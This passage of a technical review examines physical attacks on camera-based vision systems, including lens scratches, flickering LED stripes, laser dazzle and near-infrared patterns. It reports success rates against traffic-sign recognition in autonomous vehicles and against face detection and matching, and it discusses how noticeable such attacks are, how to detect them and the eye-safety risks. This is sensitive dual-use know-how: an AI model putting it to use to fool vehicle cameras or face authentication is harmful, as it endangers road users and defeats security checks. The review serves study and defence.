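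A more effective sticker would also be easier to see. In digital tests, raising the number of dots from five to ten increased the success rate from 34% to 50%, but the researchers used only six on the real stickers to keep them inconspicuous. When they removed the limits on visibility and on what a printer could produce, one attack with bright, opaque dots reached 83%.

*AdvRain* (2023) gives the dots a more natural explanation by making them resemble raindrops on the lens.

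### Scratches that appear as flare

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. Unlike a sticker, which affects every frame, a scratch can remain almost invisible in the picture until a bright light, such as a headlight or a reflection of the sun, strikes it. The scratch then scatters some of the light into a streak across the picture. The attacker can't place the streak freely, because its position depends on where the light and the scratch are.

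The attack targets software that estimates distances from a single picture, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for classifiers. In simulated night scenes, two calculated scratches made cars appear 32% closer on average to one model and 36% further away to another. Random scratches shifted the same models' estimates by only 3% and 6%. This control is weaker than the one in *Light Lies*, because a random scratch may produce a fainter streak or one that misses the car. It shows that the streak's placement matters, but it can't separate the effect of direction from that of size.

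He and colleagues also tested a scratched cover on a real camera, mounted beside an identical camera with a clean cover. As a car drove towards them, the scratches had the strongest effect at around 20 m. In the strongest case, the software estimated a distance of about 26 m from the scratched camera's picture and 20 m from the clean one's. With the car's lights off at night, the two cameras' estimates differed by an average of only 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for another. The scratches therefore had little effect on the software without a bright light, but people might still see a difference in the pictures.

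The streak can be plainly visible, and stronger attacks make it more visible. In simulated night scenes, one scratch made a third model estimate cars as 23% closer, with a PSNR of 30.0 dB. Four scratches increased the shift to 40% but lowered the PSNR to 24.3 dB, an RMS change of about 16/255. Most of that change is in the streaks, so pixels there must change by far more than this average.

He and colleagues argue that anyone who notices the streak will take it for flare from a worn or dirty lens. This is plausible, since real scratches produce similar streaks, but they didn't ask observers. A reviewer might accept one streak but become suspicious if similar ones appeared in many recordings from the same camera. Even someone who blamed the lens might have it cleaned or replaced, which could end the attack.

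Flare-removal software did not reliably remove the effect. At night, two such programs reduced a 23.0% shift to 21.5% and 19.6%. The more effective one also removed real lights from the picture, including the car's headlights.

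## Flicker experiments: patterns too fast for the eye

A flickering lamp can change a camera's picture without anyone touching the lens or projecting a pattern onto the scene. The lamp lights the whole object at once. Its brightness rises and falls hundreds or thousands of times a second, so many cameras record stripes even though people see steady light.

### How flicker turns into stripes

Most phone cameras and many car cameras have a rolling shutter. The sensor starts exposing the top row of the picture, then the next row a few microseconds later, and so on to the bottom, so each row collects the lamp's light over a slightly different period. The eye adds up light over a much longer time, so fast changes average out.

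Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, give the value of a pixel in row y as

i(x, y) = ρ l(x, y) tₑ [α + β g(y)]

g(y) = (1/tₑ) ∫ f(t) dt

where the integral runs over the exposure of row y. The sensor's gain is ρ, l(x, y) describes how the surface reflects light, and tₑ is the exposure time of each row. The room's other light has strength α, and the lamp's full strength is β. The lamp's signal, f(t), varies between 0 and 1, and g(y) is its average while row y collects light. Because g depends only on the row, the whole row becomes brighter or darker together. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs has a separate signal for each colour, so the stripes can also be coloured.

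Suppose the lamp at full power gives three times as much light as the rest of the room, and that it is on for 2 ms and off for 2 ms. If each row's exposure lasts 0.5 ms, some rows receive only the room light, with a strength of 1, and others receive the room light plus the lamp, with a strength of 4. If the exposure lasts 4 ms, it covers one full cycle, so every row receives the average of 2.5 and the stripes vanish. The eye also receives an average of 2.5.

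For flicker that rises and falls smoothly at F cycles per second, the picture keeps the fraction |sin(πFtₑ) / (πFtₑ)| of the lamp's variation. The table shows this fraction for the phone that Sayles and colleagues used. The phone reads a row about every 10 µs, and software shrinks the image from 3,024 rows to 252, so each remaining row covers about 120 µs.

| Exposure of each row | Shrunken rows collecting light at once | Variation left at 250 Hz | Variation left at 500 Hz |
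|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 4 | 97% | 90% |
| 1/750 s | 11 | 83% | 41% |
| 1/500 s | 17 | 64% | 0% |
| 1/250 s | 33 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/60 s | 139 | 4% | 3% |

A long exposure blurs the lamp's signal in time, much as defocus blurs a pattern in space. Slow flicker remains visible at longer exposures, but it makes only a few stripes. At 1/250 s, a 100 Hz signal would keep 76% of its variation and produce about three broad stripes across the picture.

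### Stripes without a size limit

Sayles and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation, on the grounds that the spatial pattern exists only in the camera and people in the room cannot see it. Their program can select any signal that the LEDs and their control chip can produce.

The changes to the picture can be very large. In their simulations, the average pixel value was 85/255 with the lamp off and 160/255 with it at full power, values they chose to match their physical experiments. A row could change by about 75/255 on average, compared with the 4/255 or 8/255 that many digital attacks allow. Someone reviewing the image would easily see the stripes, but might mistake them for the bands that ordinary mains-powered lamps sometimes leave in photographs. Strongly coloured stripes would be harder to explain that way.

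The attacker needs some of this strength because stripes give little control. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the lamp can set three colour values for each row, or 672 in all, instead of three for each pixel, or 150,528. Under the rule for random subspaces, the smallest sufficient perturbation would be about 15 times larger, but the stripes are not a random subspace, so the real factor may be quite different.

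The limited control also restricts the choice of wrong label, so Sayles and colleagues could not pick targets at random. They first ran a short untargeted attack, then chose from the unrelated labels that scored highest. Even among the three best targets for each of five objects, success in simulation ranged from 35%, for a rifle labelled "binoculars", to 99%, for a coffee mug labelled "perfume".

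The researchers lit a real mug with a pair of LEDs and photographed it with the phone. At exposures of 1/750 s and shorter, a ResNet-101 network gave the attacker's label in about 94% of photographs. The attack weakened at longer exposures and stopped working beyond 1/250 s, which fits the table. When the researchers also varied the camera's angle and distance, the success rate was 84% at 1/2000 s (167 photographs) and 72% at 1/750 s (194 photographs). These results come from one phone, one network and mainly one object.

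### Stripes across a face

Fang, Jiang and colleagues, who also wrote the survey of optical attacks discussed earlier, used a simpler signal in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023). They switched an 18-watt LED lamp fully on and off for equal times. Their program searches for an effective stripe width, spacing and angle without needing the network's weights.

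In one test, the stripes stopped software from finding a face. This worked 93% to 98% of the time against one detector and 100% of the time against two others. In another test, the stripes made face-matching software treat two different people as the same person. With the flicker at 1,250 Hz, this worked every time against all three programs from the usual test distance of 18 cm.

Both photographs in each matching test had stripes, and the shared stripes helped make the faces look alike to the software. An attacker would therefore need to control the lighting both when the system stored the legitimate user's face and when it checked the attacker's. The experiments produced thousands of photographs, but of only three volunteers.

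The detection tests ran at 500 to 1,000 Hz and the matching tests at 1,250 to 2,500 Hz, although Fang and colleagues describe the flicker as close to 2,000 Hz. They used slower flicker for detection because it makes wider dark stripes, which hide more of the face. With a shutter speed of 1/4000 s and no other light, a lamp flickering at 500 Hz would leave more than a third of the rows completely black.

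Wide stripes were also harder to remove. After the researchers applied a filter, one detector found the face again in every picture taken at 625 Hz or faster, but in none taken at 556 Hz or slower. A faster signal is harder for people to see, but its narrower stripes are easier for software to remove.

### Holding the stripes on a moving traffic sign

If the lamp and the camera are not synchronised, the stripes start at a different row in each picture. Sayles and colleagues designed their signals to work from any starting row. In a video, the stripes can still drift up or down the object, and the label may keep changing.

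Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to keep the label the same from frame to frame with a system called GhostStripe. An LED lamp beside the road lights a sign, and a tracker measures the distance to the approaching car. The system uses that distance to estimate which rows of the camera's picture the sign fills, and adjusts the lamp's flicker pattern to match. It also repeats the pattern at the camera's frame rate so the stripes stay in place.

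In this version, called GhostStripe1, the attacker does not control where the stripes settle, so they cannot choose which wrong label results. GhostStripe2 adds a sensor on the power wire of the car's camera to detect when each frame starts. The attacker can then position the stripes to aim for a particular label, but needs physical access to the car beforehand.

The researchers drove a car past a real stop sign at around 10 km/h in daylight. GhostStripe1 caused a wrong label in an average of 81.5% of frames, but the most common wrong label appeared in only about half. GhostStripe2 produced the chosen label, "priority road", in 83.2% of frames. The 94% and 97% in the paper's summary of results come from the best runs. The earlier method, without timing control, caused errors in 54.5% of frames, and its most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4%.

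Random coloured stripes, like the random delays in the lens experiment, had almost no effect. In a test with a stationary camera, GhostStripe1 worked far less well on "yield" signs than on "stop" signs, and a version without access to the network's weights never changed the "yield" label.

The farther away a sign is, the fewer stripes fit on it. A sign 75 cm tall and 20 m away fills about 150 rows of the image, and this camera reads a row every 30 µs, so it reads the whole sign in 4.5 ms. At an exposure of 1/1000 s, about 33 rows collect light at once, which leaves room for several distinct stripes. At 1/250 s, about 133 rows collect light at once, so nearly the whole sign gets the same average light. In a scale model of the road, targeted attacks had a high success rate at exposures of 1/750 s or shorter and never succeeded at 1/250 s.

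Guo and colleagues did not test whether people notice the attack. They suggest asking observers to rate how suspicious a sign looks under ordinary lamps, under flickering lamps and with stickers on it.

### Dazzling the camera with short pulses

An attacker can also aim a light source straight at the camera. This takes much less power than lighting an object, because the light reaches the camera directly instead of by reflection. In *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, Stein and Stern (2023) used a 5 mW red laser that sent a few short pulses during each frame. Each pulse left a bright, saturated band across the picture.

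The width of the band barely depends on the length of a short pulse. Even a pulse that lasts 1 µs reaches every row that is collecting light at that moment, which in their camera was about 37 rows. Shortening the pulse from 2 µs to 1 µs therefore leaves the band the same width but halves the average power. According to Stein and Stern, the eye responds only to this average:

power seen by the eye = duty cycle × power of the source

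The duty cycle is the share of time that the source is on. They calculate the largest duty cycle, d, at which a person would not notice the source:

d = L^(1−T) × (C + 1) / (683 × e × V × S × g(θ))

L is the brightness of the background, and C is the contrast a person needs to see a small light against it. The variable e is the power per unit area reaching the sensor while the laser is on, and is set at 50 mW/cm². V is the eye's sensitivity to the laser's colour, and 683 converts power into visible brightness. S and T are constants from research on how light scatters inside the eye. The function g(θ) describes how this scattered light falls off with the angle θ, and depends on the person's age and eye pigment.

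For a 30-year-old, g is about a tenth as large at 15° as at 5°, so at 15° the source can be on for about ten times as long and stay below the threshold. A brighter background also helps the attacker, because the light has to stand out against it to be noticed.

Stein and Stern then attacked a ResNet50 network that was looking at a coffee mug.

| Pulse length | Duty cycle | Success rate | Calculated to be invisible beyond |
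|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 0.01% | 85% | 5° |
| 70 µs | 0.85% | about 98% | 15° |

The 85% comes from 254 trials with four pulses in each frame. Longer pulses raised the success rate by 13 percentage points but used 70 times the average power. If the angle is measured at the laser, and the laser is 10 m from the camera, people more than 0.9 m to the side of the camera should not see the source when the pulses are short. For the long pulses, that distance rises to 2.7 m.

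No observers checked these distances. The researchers also ran the physical attack in the dark, to give the classifier the best possible conditions when the laser was off. By their formula, the laser is easiest to see against a dark background, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work against a background bright enough to help hide it.

The calculation may overstate how easily an attacker can hide the light. It relies on earlier work that puts the contrast needed to recognise a small target at about 1, so a light could be nearly twice as bright as its background and still count as unseen. Research on glare normally measures θ from a person's line of sight, while Stein and Stern measure it from the camera's axis. If θ should be measured from the line of sight, someone standing well to the side could make the source visible by turning to look at it, provided enough of the beam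 reached their eyes.

The eye may also not respond only to average power when pulses are very short. Greene and Morrison (2026), in *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law*, showed people letters that flickered at 250 Hz, too fast for them to see the individual flashes. The letters' average brightness always matched the background. People did about as well as guessing at identifying outline letters when each flash lasted half the cycle, but identified about 75% when each flash lasted only 2 µs.

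The duty cycle in that test was 0.05%, between the two values in the dazzle experiment. But the letters went dark between flashes, so they were darker than their surroundings most of the time, while a laser only adds light. The result shows that average power can fail to predict visibility, but it doesn't show that people would have seen this laser.

Someone reviewing the images would easily see the pulses' effect, because four pulses dazzle about 150 rows of the picture. Stein and Stern report no comparison with randomly timed pulses, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the calculated timing and how many from the bands covering part of the mug.

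### How fast flicker has to be

The flicker-fusion rate is the rate above which a flickering light looks steady. Researchers usually put it at 50 to 90 Hz, but it varies between people and conditions. *The speed of sight* (Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024) found differences of roughly 30 Hz between healthy participants. The rate also rises with the logarithm of the light reaching the retina, a relationship known as the Ferry–Porter law, so a brighter lamp has to flicker faster to look steady. *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance* (Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read, 2023) examined this law for very bright light.

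These rates apply to an evenly lit area. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015) tested ten people with a projector. When the whole area flickered together, people stopped seeing the flicker at about 65 Hz. When the projector lit the left and right halves in turn, creating a sharp edge between them, everyone saw flicker above 200 Hz, the median viewer saw it up to about 500 Hz, and several people saw it above 800 Hz. Two people who repeated the test with the projector out of focus were less sensitive to the flicker, which suggests that the edge was responsible.

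This result suggests people might notice an earlier attack on face recognition that Fang and colleagues describe. The attack alternates a projected pattern with a second image that hides it, and relies on people blending the two at rates above 25 Hz. That 25 Hz threshold is below even the ordinary flicker-fusion rate, and the images contain edges.

### The phantom array

Davis and his co-authors attribute their result to saccades, the fast jumps that eyes make several times a second. During a saccade, the image of a steady light smears across the retina, while a flickering light leaves a row of separate spots or dashes known as the phantom array.

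The spacing of the dashes depends on the flicker rate and the speed of the eye. At 450° per second, the eye moves 0.45° during one cycle of a 1,000 Hz light, so the dashes form a pattern of 2.2 cycles per degree, in the range where people are most sensitive to contrast. At 11,000 Hz, the pattern has 24 cycles per degree, close to the limit of normal acuity.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Saccadic eye movement speed is related to variations in phantom array effect*, measured how often people could see this effect. Participants moved their eyes across a tiny, bright LED in a dark room. The LED flickered once at the test rate and once at 60,000 Hz, and participants had to say which time the dashes appeared, so guessing would give 50%. Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026), in *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, used a dimmer red light and asked people to count the dashes.

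| Flicker rate | Cycles per degree at 450°/s | Correct answers (Kang and colleagues, 30° saccades) | Observers who reported dashes (Stanikunas and colleagues, 40° saccades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 2.2 | 94% | 16 of 19 |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.4 | 92% | 3 of 19 |
| 3,000 Hz | 6.7 | 87% | 1 of 19 |
| 5,000 Hz | 11 | 78% | – |
| 11,000 Hz | 24 | 60% | – |

The studies differ sharply at 2,000 Hz. Kang and colleagues' LED was more than a hundred times brighter, and a forced choice can reveal impressions too faint for people to count. The researchers also excluded the six of their 27 recruits who could not see the effect at 1,000 Hz. If those six had taken part and guessed, the average at that rate would have been about 84%.

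Both experiments used conditions that make the dashes easy to see. Participants looked at a small light against a dark background and knew what to look for. A large, diffuse lamp in a well-lit room would produce less contrast. The review *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (2026) notes that the phantom array is easiest to see when it differs from the scene around it, for example at night.

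People can also notice fast flicker without moving their eyes. A hand waved under a flickering lamp can appear as a series of separate hands, which is called the stroboscopic effect. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* (2022), another review, cites reports of this effect at flicker rates above 1,000 Hz.

### Are the attacks invisible?

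Fang and colleagues assume that nobody sees flicker above 200 Hz. Their detection tests ran at 500 to 1,000 Hz, where most observers in the phantom-array studies saw dashes. At 2,500 Hz, the frequency of their fastest matching test, whether people see dashes depends much more on the observer and the lamp.

The signals that Sayles and colleagues used are harder to assess, because each one contains many flicker rates. The whole signal repeats once per picture, about every 31 ms. If it is brighter in the first half of each repeat than in the second, the lamp also flickers at about 32 Hz, well below the fusion rate. A signal could avoid this by keeping its slow changes small, but the published method doesn't require this, and the researchers did not test the signals on observers.

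GhostStripe has the same problem at its camera's rate of 30 frames per second. In the earlier example, the sign occupies only about 5.5 ms of each 33 ms frame, including the exposure. If the lamp stayed dark for the rest, people would see it flash. Guo and colleagues recognise this risk, and when the system does not synchronise with the camera, they fill the rest of the frame with repeats of the signal.

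The dazzle pulses also repeat with each frame, 30 times a second. Unevenly spaced pulses could make the laser appear to flicker if it were bright enough to see, and the visibility formula does not account for this flicker.

An attacker cannot escape these problems just by making the lamp flicker faster. An exposure of tₑ removes flicker at 1/tₑ and leaves at most about a fifth of the variation at higher rates. Against a camera at 1/750 s, most of the useful signal must therefore stay below 750 Hz, where people can still see a phantom array. To use only flicker above 11,000 Hz, the attacker would need a camera with an exposure of less than 1/11,000 s, shorter than in any of these experiments. The rows of the picture would also limit the stripes, because one cycle at 11,000 Hz is shorter than the 120 µs covered by each row in the phone experiment.

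People can see the lamp even when they can't see it flicker. In the example where the lamp is three times as strong as the room light, having it on half the time makes the scene two and a half times as bright. The light also has a tint if the red, green and blue signals have different averages. Sayles and colleagues expect people to see an ordinary lamp, and they suggest that an attacker might take over a smart bulb already in the room. Someone who noticed a phantom array might not be alarmed, since many car lights also flicker. In these cases the attack would be inconspicuous, even if the flicker were not strictly imperceptible.

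### Shutters, room light and exposure

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so g has the same value in every row and the stripes disappear. A flickering lamp can still make whole pictures brighter, darker or differently coloured, but it cannot add a pattern to them. Guo and colleagues recommend global-shutter cameras as a defence, but note that they cost more. They also suggest exposing the rows in a random order, which would scatter the planned stripes across the picture.

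Other light weakens the stripes. If some rows receive the lamp's full power and others none, the contrast between them is β / (2α + β), where β is the strength of the lamp and α that of the other light. This is 60% when the lamp is three times as strong as the other light, 33% when they are equal, and 5% when the lamp is a tenth as strong. The attacker's signal also has to match the light level. Sayles and colleagues could not find a single signal that worked over a wide range, so they computed a separate one for each level.

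Direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux, so a lamp would have to add 10,000 lux to reach a tenth of that. Guo and colleagues used 30 LED units to attack a sign in partly cloudy weather, and they suggest that an attacker would have to avoid direct sun.

In a dim room, the lamp easily outshines the other light, but a camera on automatic settings usually lengthens its exposure to collect enough light, which washes out the stripes. Sayles and colleagues expect attackers to use their method in low or controlled indoor light, yet they got their best results with exposures of 1/750 s and shorter. Fang and colleagues set their phone to 1/4000 s and a high ISO of 3200. Cameras in moving cars are more likely to have suitable settings, because they usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 s to avoid motion blur.

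## Near-infrared experiments: light outside human vision

Near-infrared light has slightly longer wavelengths than deep red light. People hardly see it even when it is steady, so an attacker who uses it doesn't need to make a lamp flicker. Many camera sensors, however, record it as ordinary pixel values.

### How the eye and the sensor respond

Camera sensors are made of silicon, which detects a particle of light (photon) if it has enough energy to free an electron. Photons have less energy at longer wavelengths, but silicon can detect them up to about 1,100 nm. The pigments in the eye need more energy, so the eye's response fades well short of that wavelength.

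The table compares the eye with silicon. The eye's values come from the standard daylight curve of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE). The silicon values are estimates for a layer 3 µm thick, a plausible depth for a small sensor.

| Wavelength | Eye's sensitivity (peak = 1) | Light the silicon absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| 555 nm (green) | 1 | 84% |
| 700 nm (deep red) | 0.004 | 43% |
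| 780 nm | 0.000015 | 26% |
| 830 nm | 0.0000005 | 18% |
| 940 nm | Beyond the end of the curve | 5% |

The eye is about two million times less sensitive to light at 830 nm than to green light, but the silicon in a camera sensor still absorbs about a fifth as much at 830 nm as it does of green light.

The red, green and blue filters over a colour sensor's pixels all let some infrared through, so the camera records it as a false colour. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) notes that these sensors typically have a small peak in sensitivity between 800 and 900 nm. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues lit a face with an 850 nm lamp and found that the blue values rose almost three times as much as the green ones, which produced a light purple spot. With other sensors the spot can be red, magenta or orange, so someone reviewing the image may see a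 coloured patch that was invisible to bystanders.

### Infrared-cut filters

Most commercial cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, which would spoil the colours in photographs. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju et al., 2024) reports that some self-driving vehicles use cameras without this filter because they work better in the dark. Manufacturers seldom disclose this. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) adds that filters cost money and make lane markings harder to detect.

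Kühr's group photographed a traffic sign with a pattern of infrared light in front of it, using the same type of sensor with and without a filter. Two networks misclassified every picture taken without the filter and none of those taken with it. In an earlier test described in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), lasers and visible LEDs could blind a vehicle camera, but the camera's filter blocked the light from an infrared LED.

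Not every filter blocks all infrared. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested the phones and laptops around them, and all responded to infrared, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s. If a filter passes 1% of the light, an attacker needs a lamp 100 times as strong to make the same change. The filter test in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* shows that a good filter stops one display, but enough light from a stronger source might still get through a leaky filter.

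The 2020 survey suggests giving vehicle cameras the removable infrared-blocking filter that some security cameras have. The filter would protect the camera by day but not at night, when the camera removes it and there is the least other light to mask an infrared lamp.

A camera that lights the scene with its own infrared lamp can't use a filter that blocks infrared. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) describes an attack on such cameras in which the attacker needs no light source. The attack exploits how little brightness varies in near-infrared images, which the paper attributes to the camera's response and the way dyed cloth reflects infrared. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) claims to propose the first physical attack on near-infrared face recognition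 that people can't perceive.

### From faces to traffic signs

Early work used infrared to hide faces. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), Yamada and colleagues pioneered the approach with near-infrared LEDs in a visor. Zhou's group mounted small LEDs under the peak of a cap to light the wearer's face. Face-detection software found no face in any frame of a five-second video.

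They also tried to make the software mistake the wearer for someone else. The experimenter succeeded in impersonating four people, chosen at random from those whose faces the software already rated as fairly similar to his. The paper's often-quoted success rate of over 70% comes from a computer simulation. The 2024 survey concludes that infrared is generally better for avoiding recognition than for impersonation.

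In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) attacked vehicle cameras by pointing infrared light straight at them. According to Sato's group, this could create false objects and disrupt a car's estimate of its own position, but the attacker had to keep a strong lamp aimed at a moving camera.

Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by aiming an infrared laser at a traffic sign from up to 25 m away. The spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign in the outdoor tests. The untargeted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors, with a car moving at up to 13 km/h.

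### Choosing the wrong label

Zimmer's group wanted to choose the label the network gave a sign. They placed a printed transparent film in front of an infrared lamp to cast a pattern of shaded squares onto the sign. The lamp brightened the rest of the sign in the camera's picture. Their program could search for a pattern using only the network's scores, without its weights.

They tested five kinds of error on real signs, using ten patterns for each, under about 1,000 lux of other light. The first two rows give the share of patterns that worked with a stationary camera. The last two give the share of video frames in which the attack worked as a car approached from 30 m.

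| Test | Lower speed limit | Higher speed limit | Stop sign read as speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Car at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |

Ten patterns are too few to distinguish 100% from a somewhat lower rate.

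The researchers also moved the camera between 4 and 9 m from the sign along the road, and between 1.5 and 2.5 m to the side, which changed the viewing angle from 27° to 10°. The attack's success rate averaged over 90% in almost every position. It dropped at one of the steeper angles, where less of the reflected infrared reached the camera, and at longer distances when the camera was closest to the line of the sign, because the lamp's reflection became more prominent.

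In simulations with German signs, the attack's success rate was mostly above 90% in ambient light below 2,000 lux, but only around 70% for making the network read a stop sign as a speed limit. On the real signs, a 12 W lamp at 808 nm made visible patterns in the camera's picture at up to 1,100 lux. A 5 W lamp at 850 nm did so only up to 300 lux.

The lamp without a pattern did not change the label, but the pattern did not always have to be carefully calculated. In a simulated test in dim light, where any wrong label counted as a success, squares placed at random succeeded about half as often as those chosen by the best search method. This suggests that the infrared attack changes the picture much more than the faint perturbations in digital attacks do.

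### Can people see the light?

Zimmer and colleagues call the attack stealthy because people cannot see infrared and because the device, about 20 cm long, is small enough to hide behind a bush. They report no tests with observers.

The CIE curve allows a rough check. At 808 nm, the eye has about 0.000002 of its peak sensitivity. At the peak, a watt of light gives 683 lumens, so 12 W at 808 nm gives only about 0.017 lumens. Spread over a sign 60 cm across, that adds 0.06 lux. The contrast between the lit and shaded squares then depends on the other light:

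| Other light on the sign | Contrast for a bystander |
|---|---|
| 1,000 lux | 0.003% |
| 10 lux | 0.3% |
| 1 lux | 3% |

At 1,000 lux, the contrast is less than a hundredth of the 0.5% that people can typically detect in good light, so human vision hardly limits how strong the attacker can make the pattern. In near darkness, someone might see a faint red pattern, although people also need more contrast in dim light. Assuming that all 12 W reaches the sign as light raises the estimate, while ignoring the shorter wavelengths that an LED also emits lowers it.

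The lamp may be easier to see than its pattern. People who look straight at the infrared LEDs on a security camera can often see a dull red glow. Longer wavelengths reduce the glow, but camera sensors also respond less to them.

In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues use a picture from an ordinary camera with an infrared filter to illustrate what the human eye sees. This is a reasonable illustration, but it cannot replace a test with people, because a filtered camera and an eye do not respond identically.

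### A spinning display

Kühr's group put 860 nm LEDs on spinning blades in front of a stop sign. The camera recorded the moving lights as a bright disc or two wedges. At 5 to 20 m, a ResNet-50 network misclassified the sign in at least 99.7% of frames. A ConvNeXt network misclassified it in 41% to 100% of frames, depending on the distance and the shape. When the blades spun with the LEDs off, both networks classified every frame correctly.

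The attack's success varied by model. It failed against Faster R-CNN, an object detector, in seven of eight tests with a stop sign. In tests with a moving car and a speed-limit sign, the share of misclassified frames ranged from 23% to 98% across seven networks.

The most common wrong label was often "no vehicles", a German sign that shows a white disc with a red border. A red sign with a bright white blob in the middle looks much like it, and anyone who reviewed the picture would see the blob. When the researchers placed the display poorly on the stop sign, it rarely worked at 5 or 10 m, but at 20 m the full disc still fooled ResNet-50 in every frame.

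The camera's exposure has to last for at least one turn of the display, so the attack doesn't work in bright daylight. Rolling-shutter flicker attacks have the opposite problem because they need short exposures.

A bystander may not see the infrared, but the spinning blades are 10 to 30 cm across and sit in front of the sign. Kühr and colleagues describe the device as transparent while it spins, but they report no test of whether people notice it.

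### Detecting infrared patterns in the picture

Software can look for the traces that infrared leaves in a picture. Zimmer's group used an existing program, Segment Anything, to divide a picture of a sign into separate shapes. The group's infrared patterns add many shapes and edges, so the detector flags the picture when the count exceeds a threshold.

With a stationary camera, the detector missed about 2% of the attacked pictures and raised no false alarms. Its F1-score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99%. With the camera in a moving car, the detector missed 25.3% of attacked pictures, and the F1-score fell to 85%. Distant signs are small in the picture, which makes their shapes harder to separate.

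The 99% figure comes from 54 clean pictures and 400 attacked ones, and the researchers appear to have set the threshold using the same pictures. The best threshold was 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one, so a single setting would not have given both results. Counting shapes would also be less useful against a single laser spot or a bright disc.

Kühr's detector checks the colours around overexposed areas, where infrared produces very high red and blue values more often than very high green ones, at least with the sensor tested. The detector raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean pictures, but it caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the test. Sato's group report catching 96% of laser-spot attacks, with false alarms on 6.7% of clean pictures. Wang and colleagues propose software that detects infrared by its distinctive features.

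### Limits that remain

Invisible light must change the camera's image as much as visible light would to cross the software's decision boundary. In the face simulations by Zhou's group, the program found a solution for 73% to 76% of the people whose faces the software rated as most similar to the attacker's, but for only 14% to 19% of those rated least similar.

An infrared lamp also gives an attacker less control than a colour projector does. Light of one wavelength raises a pixel's red, green and blue values in a fixed ratio, so the attacker can control one value per pixel instead of three. If the direction of this colour change were random relative to the network's gradient, the smallest l2 change needed for the attack to succeed would grow by a factor of about √3, or 1.7.

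Diffraction blurs the image slightly more at longer wavelengths. For the f/2.8 lens in the optical example, moving from 550 to 808 nm increases the Airy radius from 1.9 to 2.8 µm, but the lens still passes almost 99% of the contrast at the finest frequency in the whole-frame picture. Many lenses also focus infrared at a slightly different distance from visible light, which adds some defocus. Neither effect matters much for Zimmer's patterns, because each square was 14 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

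Sunlight is a greater obstacle. If all 12 W from Zimmer's lamp reached a sign 60 cm across, the sign would receive about 42 W/m². Direct sunlight delivers around 1,000 W/m², much of it at wavelengths that an unfiltered sensor detects. A laser can concentrate its light on a smaller area, but it is more dangerous to the eyes, which focus near-infrared light onto the retina. Because the light looks so dim, people may not blink or turn away.

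Lamps can also be harmful at close range. Zhou's group estimated that their LEDs delivered up to 2,100 W/m² to the wearer's face, and they ran only a few trials because of possible health risks. The experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection recommends limiting infrared exposure at the eye to about 830 W/m² for one minute, and to 100 W/m² for periods longer than about 17 minutes.
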